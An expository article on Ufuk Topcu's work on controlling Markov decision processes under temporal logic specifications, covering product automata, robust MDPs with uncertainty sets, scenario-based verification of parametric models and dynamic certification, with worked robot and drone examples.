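# Ufuk Topcu's work on Markov decision processes under temporal logic constraints

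## Stating a task in temporal logic and reducing it to reaching a set of states

Ufuk Topcu is a professor of aerospace engineering at the University of Texas at Austin, where he directs the Autonomous Systems Group. According to his university profile page, *Ufuk Topcu*, he works mostly at the intersection of formal methods (the mathematical specification and checking of systems), reinforcement learning and control theory. His co-authors on the control of random systems under temporal logic include Eric Wolff and Richard Murray, Jie Fu, and a group around Nils Jansen, Sebastian Junges and Joost-Pieter Katoen.

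A robot may have to inspect two sites in a given order while staying out of danger, even though its actions do not always have the intended result because, for example, its wheels slip. The engineer wants a rule for choosing actions that maximises the probability of completing the task, and a proof of what that probability is. Many methods for decisions under uncertainty maximise a sum of rewards, so the designer has to translate the task into numbers by hand. Topcu and his colleagues instead write the task as a logical formula and let an algorithm compute the rule. Computer scientists had already solved this problem for fully known models. Topcu's contributions build on that solution to handle models whose probabilities are uncertain or initially unknown.

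### Models, policies and formulas

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and, for every state q and every action a available there, a probability P(q, a, q′) of moving to each state q′. These probabilities add up to 1 for each state and action, and they depend only on the current state and action. A labelling function assigns each state the atomic propositions that hold there, which are yes-or-no facts such as "the robot is at A" or "the light is green". An infinite run through the states therefore produces an infinite sequence of labels, and a task is a condition on that sequence.

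A policy picks the actions. A memoryless policy uses only the current state, while a finite-memory policy also uses one of finitely many memory values, which it updates during the run. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023), a survey that Topcu co-wrote, illustrates the difference with cars at an intersection. At a traffic light, a car can act on the current colour alone, but at a stop sign it needs to remember which cars arrived earlier. Once a policy is fixed, no choices remain, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain and every temporal formula has a definite probability of being satisfied.

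Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced as a specification language in 1977, builds formulas from atomic propositions, the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨), and a few operators for time:

- ○φ ("next") holds if φ holds one step later.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that one.
- ◇φ ("eventually") holds if φ holds now or at some later step.
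- □φ ("always") holds if φ holds now and at every later step.

For two traffic lights, □(¬g₁ ∨ ¬g₂) is the safety requirement that the lights are never green at the same time. The formula □◇g₁ expresses recurrence. At every step, light 1 is green or will be green later, so it is green infinitely often. Nesting one ◇ inside another expresses ordered visits. For example, ◇(A ∧ ◇B) holds if a robot reaches A at some point and B afterwards. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues use this nesting for a robot that moves on a grid and must visit one cell, then a second, then three more in any order, while avoiding three forbidden cells.

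The nested formula allows the robot to visit B before its first visit to A, provided that it visits B again later. To rule that out, an engineer has to add (¬B) U A. Small differences like this between a sentence and its formula are easy to miss, and the later steps of the method won't reveal them because they all use the formula as the definition of success.

A formula can also be impossible to satisfy. Singapore's driving handbooks suggest leaving a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle and prohibit crossing a solid double white line. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues point out that when a car is badly parked on a narrow road, a driver who wants to get past must break one of these rules. If a specification includes both rules as "always" requirements and also requires getting past the parked car, every policy scores 0 on that road, and the engineer can't tell from the score which rule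 to relax.

LTL formulas describe infinite runs. *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) gives persistent surveillance and repetitive supply delivery as examples of robot tasks that call for them, and neither task has a natural last step.

### From the formula to a set of target states

The method for a known MDP comes from probabilistic model checking, a branch of computer science that calculates how likely a system with random behaviour is to meet its specification. In *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis (1995) modelled a concurrent program as a Markov chain in which a scheduler picks the next transition at some states. They asked whether a temporal formula holds with probability 1 even under the worst scheduler. A control engineer replaces the scheduler with a policy and looks for the best one.

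Several groups adopted this reduction at about the same time. Ding, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *MDP Optimal Control under Temporal Logic Constraints*, built on their earlier adaptation of probabilistic model checking and added a cost to minimise between repeated visits. Wolff, Topcu and Murray (2012), in *Robust control of uncertain Markov Decision Processes with temporal logic specifications*, credit probabilistic model checking for the step that combines the model and the formula. Fu and Topcu (2014), in *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints*, present the whole construction as a standard method. *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* still describes it as a typical approach.

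The construction first turns the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton, a finite machine whose current state and the next label of the run determine its next state. Its acceptance condition is a list of pairs (J, K) of sets of automaton states. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, it enters J only finitely often and K infinitely often. For "eventually always p", two states are enough, one for steps at which p holds and one for steps at which p fails. With the first state in K and the second in J, the automaton accepts exactly the runs in which p fails only finitely many times.

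Next, the algorithm combines the MDP and the automaton into a product MDP. Each state of the product is a pair (q, s), where q is a state of the original MDP and s is a state of the automaton that records how far the run has progressed on the task. When the original MDP moves from q to q′ under action a, the automaton moves from s to the single state s′ determined by s and the label of q′. The product therefore moves from (q, s) to (q′, s′) with the same probability as in the original MDP, P(q, a, q′).

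Tracking the automaton's state alongside the MDP's is sound only if the automaton is deterministic. A nondeterministic automaton may offer several next states for the same label, and it accepts a run if any of the resulting paths is accepting. Given a complete run, one can search for an accepting path, but in an MDP the next state has to be chosen before the rest of the run is known. For example, the formula ○heads ∨ ○tails is true with probability 1 for a fair coin toss. A nondeterministic automaton for it could branch at the start, with one branch that accepts only heads and another that accepts only tails. A product that has to commit to a branch before the toss succeeds half the time, so the computed probability is 1/2 instead of 1. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis trace the difficulty of the verification problem to this nondeterminism. If the automaton is deterministic, or "almost" deterministic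 in a sense they make precise, their central decision problem takes only polynomial time.

Making an automaton deterministic can greatly increase its number of states. A formula of length n has a nondeterministic Büchi automaton, which accepts when it visits a given set of states infinitely often, with at most 2^O(n) states. A deterministic automaton has to track every state the nondeterministic one might currently be in, plus some history for the acceptance condition. For an automaton with N states, Shmuel Safra's 1988 construction produces a deterministic one with up to 2^O(N log N) states. Substituting 2^O(n) for N gives the bound of 2^(2^O(n)) that *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (2020) states for Rabin automata. The more general Rabin condition is also necessary, because no deterministic Büchi automaton can recognise "eventually always p".

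No algorithm can avoid the doubly exponential worst case, because Courcoubetis and Yannakakis proved that the problem for MDPs is complete for doubly exponential time, meaning that it is as hard as any problem solvable within that time. *Lazy Probabilistic Model Checking without Determinisation* (2013) contrasts this with Markov chains, which contain no choices and for which the problem is complete for polynomial space, a much lower class. The problem is more manageable in practice because the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model and, as Courcoubetis and Yannakakis remark, programs tend to be large and specifications short.

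The next step is to find the parts of the product where the system can satisfy the formula with probability 1. An end component is a set of product states, with an action assigned to each, such that the system never leaves the set under those actions and can get from any state in it to any other. Within the set, the system visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. The end component is accepting if, for some pair (J, K), it contains no state from J and at least one from K. A system that enters an accepting end component and follows the assigned actions will therefore satisfy the formula with probability 1. Under any policy, a run settles in some end component with probability 1, and it satisfies the formula only if that component is accepting. Finding the accepting end components requires only the graph of possible transitions, not their probabilities, which becomes important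 once those probabilities are uncertain.

The problem of satisfying a requirement on infinite behaviour is now one of finding a policy that maximises the probability of entering an accepting end component. This can be solved by linear programming. The linear program has a variable p_v between 0 and 1 for each product state v, with p_v = 1 on the target states. For every other state and every action, p_v must be at least the average of the next states' values, weighted by the transition probabilities. The smallest value at the initial state that meets all these constraints is the maximum probability of success. Fu and Topcu note that a memoryless policy without randomisation attains this maximum on the product. In the original MDP, the same policy uses finite memory to store the automaton's state.

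### A robot at a hub

Suppose a robot starts at a hub, where it can wait safely or set out for A or B. A trip to A succeeds with probability 0.9 and a trip to B with probability 0.8. If a trip fails, the robot ends up somewhere unsafe. From A and from B, it returns to the hub without risk. Its task is to visit A, then B, and never be unsafe, which is written in temporal logic as ◇(A ∧ ◇B) ∧ □¬unsafe.

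A memoryless policy applies the same rule every time the robot is at the hub. If the rule is to wait, the robot never reaches A. If the rule is to go to A, the robot keeps travelling to A and never visits B, and if the rule is to go to B, it never visits A. All three rules score 0. Choosing between A and B at random each time also scores 0, because the robot may well complete both visits but never stops travelling, so with probability 1 some later trip fails.

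The automaton for this task has four states: A still to come, B still to come, done, and violated. In its one accepting pair, J is empty and K contains only "done". The robot can reach eight of the product's sixteen states. Only one of these, the hub with the task done, forms an accepting end component, with the action "wait". Working backwards from there gives the best action at the hub for each stage of the task.

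| Progress on the task | Best action at the hub | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Both visits done | wait | 1 |
| A visited, B still to come | go to B | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |
| A still to come | go to A | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |

The policy needs three memory values because the robot has to come back to the hub, so it must remember whether it has finished as well as whether it has been to A. With only two memory values and no randomisation, it would have two rules for the hub instead of the three it needs. If the robot could stay at B for good, one bit recording whether it has been to A would be enough to give the same 0.72.

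Waiting also shows why the linear program looks for the smallest solution. At the hub with A still to come, the constraint for "wait" is p ≥ p, which any number satisfies, so a value of 1 would meet every constraint at that state even though no policy achieves it. Reading the policy off the finished values can also fail, because waiting one step and then acting well has a value of 0.72, the same as setting out at once, so the policy could choose to wait at every step and never set out, which has a value of 0. To obtain a policy, Wongpiromsarn and colleagues use a dual linear program, whose variables are the expected number of times the policy takes each action in each state. The ratios of these numbers give the policy.

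### Two meanings of "high probability"

The figure 0.72 is the probability that a run satisfies the task, assuming the 0.9 and the 0.8 are correct. If an engineer estimated those two numbers from trial runs, there is also a second probability, the confidence that a claim based on the data is right. This one reflects the chance involved in which data the engineer happened to collect.

Fu and Topcu distinguish confidence in the learning process from the learned policy's probability of success. Their algorithm returns, with confidence at least 1 − δ, a policy whose probability of success is within ε of the best possible. In the hub example, the best possible probability is 0.72. With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.02, if the entire learning process were repeated many times, at least 95% of the repetitions would be expected to yield a policy that succeeds with probability 0.70 or more. A robot with such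 a policy may still fail in three runs out of ten. More data can bring the confidence close to 1, but it can't raise the probability of success above 0.72, because the terrain limits it.

Confusing the two can lead to serious errors when data are scarce. An engineer who sends the robot on five trial trips to A and five to B has about a 19% chance of seeing no accidents. In that case, an engineer who treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities would compute a success probability of 1 for a robot that fails in more than a quarter of its runs.

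## Computing a policy when transition probabilities are known only within bounds

Five accident-free trips to A make some values of the success probability more plausible than others, but they don't prove that the route is safe. An engineer can keep all the plausible values and look for the policy with the best guaranteed result across them. In *Robust control of uncertain Markov Decision Processes with temporal logic specifications*, Wolff, Topcu and Murray showed how to compute such a policy for an LTL specification. Wolff's *Control of Dynamical Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2014) gives the method with full proofs.

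In their model, every state q and action a has an uncertainty set U(q, a), which contains the probability distributions over next states that the engineer considers possible. A robust policy π solves the problem

max_π min_τ P(φ holds under π and τ),

where φ is the specification and τ is a rule that picks a distribution from the relevant uncertainty set at every step. This is a game against an opponent, known as the environment, that sees each action and then picks the distribution that is worst for the robot. Nobody supposes that a slippery floor plots against a robot. The opponent is a device for finding a lower bound: if the true probabilities lie in the sets, the robot succeeds with at least the computed probability. The same approach works for other requirements. Dimitrova, Fu and Topcu (2016), in *Robust optimal policies for Markov decision processes with safety-threshold constraints*,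 put limits on a policy's worst-case total cost and on its worst-case probability of visiting error states.

### The uncertainty sets

The method assumes rectangularity, meaning that the environment's choice at one state and action places no limit on its choice at any other. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate a violation with two actions in the same state, where one transition probability under the second action must be twice a transition probability under the first. Rectangularity allows a small minimisation for each state and action instead of one large minimisation over whole models. Suilen and colleagues report that, for discounted rewards and convex sets, computing the worst-case value of a given policy takes polynomial time with rectangularity but is NP-hard without it, and that without it the best policy may need randomisation and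 a memory of the whole history.

The method also needs the same-support assumption, which says that all distributions in an uncertainty set give positive probability to the same next states. The engineer then knows which transitions can happen and is unsure only of their probabilities. End components depend only on which transitions are possible, so the environment can't create or destroy one, and the algorithm can find them all once, before using any probabilities. Suppose, for example, that each attempt by a robot to get through a doorway succeeds with probability p. If p lies in [0.01, 0.2], a robot that keeps trying gets through with probability 1. An interval of [0, 0.2] violates the assumption, because the environment can choose 0 every time, and the guaranteed probability of getting through drops to 0.

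The simplest uncertainty set gives each transition probability a lower and an upper bound and contains all distributions within those bounds. Likelihood sets follow the data more closely. If F(q, q′) is the observed frequency of moving from q to q′ under some action, the set for that action contains every transition matrix P with

Σ F(q, q′) log P(q, q′) ≥ β,

where the sum runs over all pairs of states and the threshold β depends on the confidence the engineer wants. The logarithm takes care of half of the same-support assumption, because a probability of 0 for a transition that occurred in the data would make the sum minus infinity. The formula puts no such restriction on transitions that never occurred, so Wolff separately requires their probability to be 0.

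The likelihood condition applies to all rows of the matrix at once, which breaks rectangularity. If one row fits its data poorly, the others have to fit theirs well to keep the sum above β. Wolff therefore projects the set onto each row, keeping every distribution that could appear in that row if all the others fitted their data as well as possible. The projection lets every row fit as poorly as the original condition allowed for only one row at a time. The enlarged set contains the original, so the guarantee remains valid but becomes weaker. Wolff still considers the result a more accurate approximation of the likelihood region than intervals.

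### The algorithm

The algorithm starts from the product MDP, in which each product state inherits the uncertainty sets of its original state. It assigns the value 1 to states in accepting end components and 0 to states from which no policy can reach such a component.

For the remaining states, the equations for the best values can have many solutions, as they did for the robot waiting at the hub. Waiting is the simplest case of an end component outside the accepting ones. The algorithm uses a construction by Luca de Alfaro to merge each such component into a single state, keeping only the actions that can lead out of it. Merging does not change the probability of success, because the robot can get between any two states of the component with probability 1, whatever the environment does. In the resulting model, the robot eventually reaches either an accepting component or a state from which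 success is impossible under every memoryless policy.

For known probabilities, a linear program would now give the answer, but Suilen and colleagues note that its natural robust counterpart is not convex. Robust value iteration instead starts with arbitrary values for the remaining states and repeats the update

V_new(v) = max_a min_{p ∈ U(v, a)} Σ_w p(w) V(w),

where v and w are product states. For each action, the inner minimisation finds the distribution under which the next state has the lowest average value. The outer maximisation then picks the action whose worst average is highest.

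Suppose that an action can lead to three states, whose current values are 1, 0.5 and 0.

| Value of next state | Interval | Nominal probability | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.5, 0.8] | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | [0.1, 0.3] | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0 | [0.1, 0.3] | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| **Average value** | | **0.75** | **0.60** |

The worst-case distribution starts by giving every state its lower-bound probability. These bounds add up to 0.7, and the remaining 0.3 goes to the least valuable states first. The state worth 0 receives 0.2, which brings it to its upper bound, and the state worth 0.5 receives the last 0.1. The first action is then worth 0.60, compared with 0.75 under the nominal probabilities. If a second action leads with certainty to a state worth 0.70, an ordinary planner chooses the first action, because 0.75 is more than 0.70. The robust update compares 0.60 with 0.70, so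 it chooses the second action and sets the state's new value to 0.70. If the nominal probabilities turn out to be right, the expected value of this choice is 0.05 lower than that of the first action.

The iteration converges because each update brings any two sets of values closer together. The states can be sorted into layers by the number of steps within which the system has some chance of finishing under every policy. Under the same-support assumption, there is some η > 0 such that every action, under every distribution in its set, moves the system at least one layer closer to the end with probability at least η. The value at the end is fixed, so the error there is zero, and the chance of moving towards the end shrinks the errors elsewhere. Wolff makes this precise by dividing the error at each state by a weight that increases with the layer. With η = 0.5 and two layers weighted 1 and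 1.5, for example, each update reduces the largest weighted error to at most 5/6 of its previous size. The values therefore approach the same limit from any starting point, and this limit is the best guaranteed probability of success.

An error that shrinks by a constant factor per update falls below ε after a number of updates proportional to log(1/ε), with or without uncertainty sets. For a likelihood set, each update solves the inner minimisation by bisection, which halves the range containing the answer until it is narrow enough, in about log(1/ε) steps. Wolff, Topcu and Murray give this factor as the extra computation needed for robustness. For intervals, sorting the next states by value solves the minimisation exactly, so the extra work per update doesn't depend on ε. This comparison doesn't account for the fact that a set allowing a smaller η can slow convergence.

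As with the linear program, the final values don't determine a policy, because waiting at the hub has the same value as setting out for A. The algorithm returns to the product as it was before the merger and builds a set of settled states, starting with the accepting components and the states where success is impossible. A state with only one optimal action is assigned that action and joins the set. Where several actions tie, the algorithm picks the state and action with the highest probability of moving into the set, and it repeats this until every state is settled. The robot at the hub then sets out for A. Inside an accepting component, a finite-memory policy takes the actions in turn, so that the system stays there and keeps visiting the states the specification requires.

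### A test on a simulated robot

Wolff tests the method on a simulated robot, a point mass that random disturbances push off course. The robot has to avoid unsafe cells, visit three regions in order, and then return home and stay there. The product has 437 states, and the computation took 5.7 seconds with likelihood sets, 4.7 with intervals and 0.47 with no uncertainty. The policy computed with likelihood sets had the best worst-case performance of the three. For this comparison, Wolff treated only transitions into unsafe cells as uncertain, so the test covers only part of the uncertainty.

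The guarantee depends on the true probabilities lying in the sets, which can be hard to ensure, as Wolff's data show. The estimates for the action "up" rest on 75 simulated moves, of which 61 went up, 9 stayed in the same cell, 2 went left, 1 went right, 2 jumped across several cells and none went down. Wolff sets the threshold β with a large-sample approximation, which is doubtful for outcomes that occurred only once or twice. The same-support assumption then fixes the probability of going down at 0 in every model in the set, although the 95% upper confidence bound after 75 moves with no such outcome is about 4%.

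The zero may well be correct in this example, since the strongest control input (0.3) exceeds the largest disturbance (0.225). But the method would also assign zero to a rare accident that happened to be missing from the sample, and no later step could correct this. Confidence that all the sets contain their true distributions also falls as the number of separately estimated sets grows. If 20 sets come from independent data and each contains the true distribution with 95% confidence, the chance that all 20 do is about 36%. Because the samples came from a simulator, the sets allow for sampling error but not for differences between the simulated robot and a real one.

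### Unknown transitions and more general sets

In *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) keep the same-support assumption, which they call constant support. They show that if the sets of allowed distributions are also closed, the agent and the environment both have optimal policies that need neither memory nor randomisation. The sets don't have to be polytopes. For example, an engineer can allow every distribution within a given Euclidean distance of an estimate.

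They also give an example in which the support varies. A system moves to a goal with probability p, to a dead end with probability p², and otherwise tries again. For any p above 0, it eventually reaches the goal with probability 1/(1 + p), which approaches 1 as p shrinks. At p = 0 it never moves, so the probability of success is 0. If the environment chooses p to maximize the probability of success, it therefore has no best choice.

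Their algorithm also fixes a practical weakness of value iteration. Programs often stop once an update changes the values by less than some threshold, which can be far too early. Suppose that at each step a robot succeeds with probability 0.001, fails with probability 0.001 and otherwise stays where it is. Its true probability of success is 0.5, but the first update from 0 changes the value by only 0.001. Meggendorfer and colleagues compute an upper bound alongside the lower one and stop only when the two are close. The upper bound can get stuck in end components, so their algorithm merges these components first, as Wolff's does. Their program solves models with a million states in under a minute. PRISM, a well-known probabilistic model checker, also supports worst-case analysis of interval MDPs, which its manual describes under *Uncertain Models*. Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that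 PRISM's stopping rule doesn't guarantee the accuracy of the result.

If the environment can remove transitions, it can trap the agent in one part of an end component. States in the same component may then have different values, so merging them is no longer valid. *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) makes no assumptions about the model's structure, but it addresses the narrower question of whether a policy can succeed with probability 1 whatever the environment does. The method covers reaching a target set and parity objectives, which number the states and accept a run if the largest number that appears infinitely often is even. Any LTL formula can be translated into a parity objective.

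For a target set, the algorithm first finds the states from which the environment can rule out any chance of reaching the target. It removes them, along with every state from which the environment can force a positive probability of ending up in one of them, and repeats this on the remaining states. Once the agent has some chance of reaching the target from every remaining state, it can keep trying until it succeeds, so it reaches the target with probability 1. The algorithm requires only the sets of states that the agent or the environment can force the system into with positive probability in one step, not the exact probabilities.

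Asadi and colleagues compared this algorithm with an earlier one that computes long-run average rewards. On the 288 test problems that both can handle, theirs solved 283 within a minute each and the earlier one solved 81, although the earlier one computes an exact value and theirs only answers yes or no. For the robot at the hub, whose best probability is 0.72, the answer would be no, which doesn't help an engineer choose between policies. *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (2026) also solves the parity problem for probabilities below 1 when linear inequalities can describe the uncertainty sets.

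### The cost of independence

All these methods assume rectangularity, which makes their guarantees pessimistic. An unknown probability is often a fixed number, such as the chance that a particular tyre slips on a particular floor, but these methods allow the distribution to change at every visit. Within a single model this makes no difference, because each state and action has a worst-case distribution that can be used at every visit. Meggendorfer and colleagues prove this for closed sets under the same-support assumption.

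In a product MDP, however, the same physical state appears once for every automaton state, and the environment can choose different transition probabilities for each copy. Suppose a robot passes through a junction twice, each time leaving on the left with probability p and on the right with probability 1 − p, with p between 0.4 and 0.6. Its task is to leave on the left the first time and on the right the second time. If p is fixed, the robot succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is at least 0.24. In the product, the environment can choose p = 0.4 for the first visit and p = 0.6 for the second, so the computed guarantee is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. This is a valid lower bound, but it is a third below the true worst case for a fixed p. If p can change between visits, for example because of wind, 0.16 is the correct worst case.

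The same pessimism arises between different physical states. In Wolff's point-mass experiment, the 75 moves came from a single cell, and Wolff applied the results to all the others by symmetry. The true probabilities are therefore the same across the grid, but the algorithm lets the environment make the robot drift left in one cell and right in the next. Wolff lists correlated uncertainty as a topic for future work.

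## Checking a design when the same unknown affects many states

A drone has to carry a package across a valley without hitting any obstacles. Wind pushes it off course, and on a stormy day the risk of drifting rises throughout the valley. A method that treats states as independent can combine a storm in one part of the valley with calm air in the next, in whatever way is worst for the drone. Badings, Cubuktepe, Topcu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* that this is unrealistic and can make a good design look unsafe. Their second example is a communication channel whose loss rate is the same whether the sender is testing the connection or sending data.

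### Parametric MDPs

In a parametric MDP, the transition probabilities are polynomials, such as p and 1 − p, in one or more parameters, and the same parameter can appear at many states. Replacing the parameters with numbers produces an ordinary MDP. In the junction example, p then has the same value on both visits, so the computed worst case is the true 0.24.

Engineers often ask whether some parameter values allow the system to meet its specification, or whether all of them do. The first question suits parameters that the engineer can set, but not the weather. The second is often too strict, because one rare storm in which no drone could fly safely makes the answer no. Badings and colleagues instead treat the parameters as random and ask in what share of randomly drawn conditions some policy meets the specification. At the junction, for example, suppose that p is equally likely to be anywhere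 between 0.4 and 0.6 and that the robot must succeed with probability at least 0.245. It does so when p lies between about 0.429 and 0.571, so the share is about 71%.

The drone must reach the target safely with probability at least 0.9. This probability applies to a single flight on a given day. The share is the proportion of days on which some policy meets that requirement. The engineer estimates the share from a sample of days, so any bound on it holds only with a stated confidence.

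### From a count to a bound

The engineer draws N conditions independently, for example from weather records, and doesn't need a formula for their distribution. Each draw turns the parametric model into an ordinary MDP. A model checker then computes the highest achievable probability of success, and the engineer counts how many draws fall short of the specification. The method still relies on the same-support assumption.

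Suppose all of 1,000 draws meet the specification. If the true share were below 0.01^(1/1000), which is about 0.995, the chance of seeing no failures would be below 1%. The engineer can therefore state with 99% confidence that the share is at least 0.995. For N draws without a failure and confidence 1 − δ, the bound is δ^(1/N). High confidence requires relatively few draws. To show a share of at least 99%, 459 draws without a failure are enough for 99% confidence, and 917 are enough for 99.99% confidence.

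The first theorem of Badings and colleagues shows that this bound still holds if the engineer sets the required probability after seeing the results, at a level that every draw meets. If the worst of 1,000 sampled days allows a success probability of 0.87, then with 99% confidence at least 99.5% of all days allow 0.87 or more. This claim is wrong only if all 1,000 draws missed the worst 0.5% or so of days, which has a probability of about 1%.

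The second theorem covers a requirement fixed in advance and allows failures. If k of the N draws fail, with k less than N, the lower bound on the share is the number t that solves

δ/N = Σ (N choose i) (1 − t)^i t^(N−i),

where the sum runs from i = 0 to k. With 20 failures in 100 draws, the observed share is 0.80 and the bound at 99% confidence is 0.622. Counting the draws that meet the specification as the failures gives an upper bound in the same way.

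The number of failures is unknown before sampling, so the proof divides δ by N to make the bounds for all possible counts hold at once. This is more cautious than necessary when the requirement is fixed in advance, because the number of failures then has a binomial distribution. The standard Clopper–Pearson bound for such counts, published in 1934, solves the same equation with δ in place of δ/N. It gives about 0.69 for the 20 failures. For 1,000 draws without a failure, it gives 0.995, compared with 0.989 from the second theorem.

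*Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain MDPs* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2019; conference version 2020) proposed an earlier version of the method. Badings and colleagues correct a technical error in it. They describe their bound as slightly more conservative than the old one when some samples fail. When none fail, their bound is tighter, at 0.995 instead of 0.993 after 1,000 successes.

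Neither theorem's guarantee depends on the number of states or parameters. The model checker reduces each condition, however complicated, to a single number, and all that matters is how that number compares with the requirement. For the same reason, a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. The theorems come from scenario optimisation, a general theory of decisions based on sampled constraints, in which guarantees weaken as the engineer fits more quantities to the sample. Here the engineer fits only the threshold. The policies don't count as fitted quantities, because each draw has its own.

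### The benchmarks and the drone study

Badings and colleagues tested the method on standard models from computer science and on a simulated drone. Both limits on the share in the table come from the second theorem, and each holds with 99.99% confidence.

| Model | States | Parameters | Draws | Bounds on the share | Time per 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus protocol | 272 | 2 | 25,000 | 0.290 to 0.324 | 0.45 s |
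| File-transfer protocol | 1,304 | 4 | 25,000 | 0.284 to 0.318 | 0.34 s |
| Unreliable logic gates | 865,592 | 2 | 25,000 | 0.206 to 0.237 | 157 s |
| Anonymity protocol | 8,364,409 | 2 | 25,000 | 0.420 to 0.456 | 0.17 s |
| Drone, uniform weather | about 10,000 | 900 | 5,000 | 0.906 to 0.946 | about 114 s |

The bounds are about equally tight for 272 states and for more than eight million, but the running time depends on the model because the model checker has to solve the model for every draw. Requiring more confidence changes the bounds little. For a larger version of the file-transfer protocol, raising the confidence from 90% to 99.99% lowers the bound from 0.072 to 0.070.

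For the drone, the result means that on at least 90.6% of days, some policy reaches the target with probability 0.9 or more. If wind towards the north or west is twice as likely as wind in other directions, the lower bound drops to about 77%. The calculation took 9.5 minutes for 5,000 draws. The text of the study gives 1,000 draws, but the published bounds are too narrow for a sample of that size and fit the 5,000 listed with the results. The conference version used a larger model, with 266,880 states and 2,500 parameters, which took about 22 minutes for 1,000 draws.

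These percentages are for a simulated valley, and the researchers chose the three weather distributions themselves. The study therefore shows that the calculation is feasible, but not how often a real drone could fly.

### One policy for all conditions

The method shows that a suitable policy exists on most days, but the policy may differ from day to day. Badings and colleagues assume that the operator observes the weather before the flight and then computes a policy for it. Without that observation, the share of days with a suitable policy can be very misleading. Suppose a drone must choose between two passages before it can detect the wind. An east wind makes the left passage unsafe, a west wind makes the right one unsafe, and each blows on half of all days. A safe choice exists every day, so the share is 100%, but a drone that always takes the same passage is safe on only half of them.

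Finding a single policy is harder. For policies without memory, finding the one with the best worst-case result is NP-hard even with only two possible environments, both known exactly to the engineer. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, therefore compute a good policy, though not necessarily the best, and then prove how well it performs. They also drop the assumption that the engineer knows each drawn environment exactly, and instead estimate the transition probabilities from trial runs.

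Their method splits the drawn environments into two groups. It uses the first group to find a policy, either by merging the estimated probability intervals and solving the resulting robust problem or by reinforcement learning. It then evaluates the policy on the second group, because results on the first would overstate its performance. For each environment in the second group, the trial runs give a lower bound on the policy's performance, and an extension of scenario optimisation turns these bounds into a guarantee for new environments. The extension accounts for the chance that a few of the lower bounds are wrong.

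On a version of the drone problem with 15 parameters and 4,096 states, Schnitzer and colleagues used 300 environments for the second step and up to a million trial runs in each. With 99% confidence, their policy reaches the target with probability at least 0.71 in all but 2.7% of environments. In a test on 1,000 new environments, the probability was below 0.71 in 0.3% of them. If they had known the 300 environments exactly, the formula δ^(1/N) would have limited the exceptions to 1.5%, so part of the 2.7% comes from having to estimate them. An engineer can ignore the worst results in the sample, which may raise the guaranteed performance but allows more exceptions, up to 7.5% when the ten worst are ignored.

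In *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026) consider a system whose parameters are fixed but unknown. In their example, a controller on Earth communicates with a Mars rover over two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, the probability that a message gets through is a known weighted sum of the two channels' reliabilities, θ₁ and θ₂. Data from one position therefore give information about the others. Suppose observations at one position put θ₁ between 0.88 and 0.92, and observations at another put the average of θ₁ and θ₂ between 0.78 and 0.82. Then θ₂ must lie between 0.64 and 0.76, even if the rover has never visited a position that depends on θ₂ alone.

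The algorithm keeps the parameter values that satisfy all such constraints. Finding the best policy for exactly this set is again NP-hard in general, so the algorithm enlarges the set until robust value iteration can handle it. One option is to compute the smallest and largest value that each transition probability can take within the set and treat these intervals as independent. Treating them as independent brings back some of the pessimism, but the intervals are much narrower than those estimated separately.

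For the largest rover model, which has 1.7 million states, the researchers used 100,000 trial runs to bound, with 99.9% confidence, the success probability of the policy that is optimal for the true parameters. Separate intervals gave bounds of 0 and 0.877, which are almost useless. Using the shared parameters narrowed the bounds to 0.599 and 0.635 and took only about 6% more computing time. A tighter variant, which lets the environment choose new parameter values from the set at each state and action, did not finish within two hours.

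All of this depends on the engineer specifying the right relationships between the probabilities. The method partly checks them, because if no parameter values satisfy all the constraints, the data contradict the model. At the confidence level used here, a correct model has at most a 0.1% chance of failing this check. Estimating the intervals separately can't reveal such a contradiction.

### When the conditions change

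A bound from sampled conditions holds only while new conditions come from the same distribution, so it no longer applies if the operator moves the drone to a windier valley or the climate changes. The samples also have to be independent. Weather records may not meet this requirement because one day's weather resembles the next day's, so a thousand consecutive days contain less information than the formula assumes.

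Topcu has argued that the approval of autonomous systems should take such changes into account. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022), which he co-wrote, proposes "dynamic certification", in which engineers and regulators repeatedly revise the uses and surroundings for which they approve a system. The stages are early tests in a laboratory or on a model, supervised trials that deliberately seek out difficult situations, and monitored use within the approved limits. A system can return to an earlier stage when new evidence calls for it. The paper compares this process with the way the US Food and Drug Administration first approves drugs for limited uses. The comparison is imperfect because a system that learns may have changed since it passed its tests, while a drug's composition stays the same after approval.

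They suggest using parametric MDPs in the early stage of design. In their example, a drone that loses its network connection must land wherever it is, and it might land on a delivery robot. The probability of losing the connection is a parameter, with a higher value in a city than in a suburb. Engineers can compare the risk in both places before they build anything, and update the parameter once they have data.

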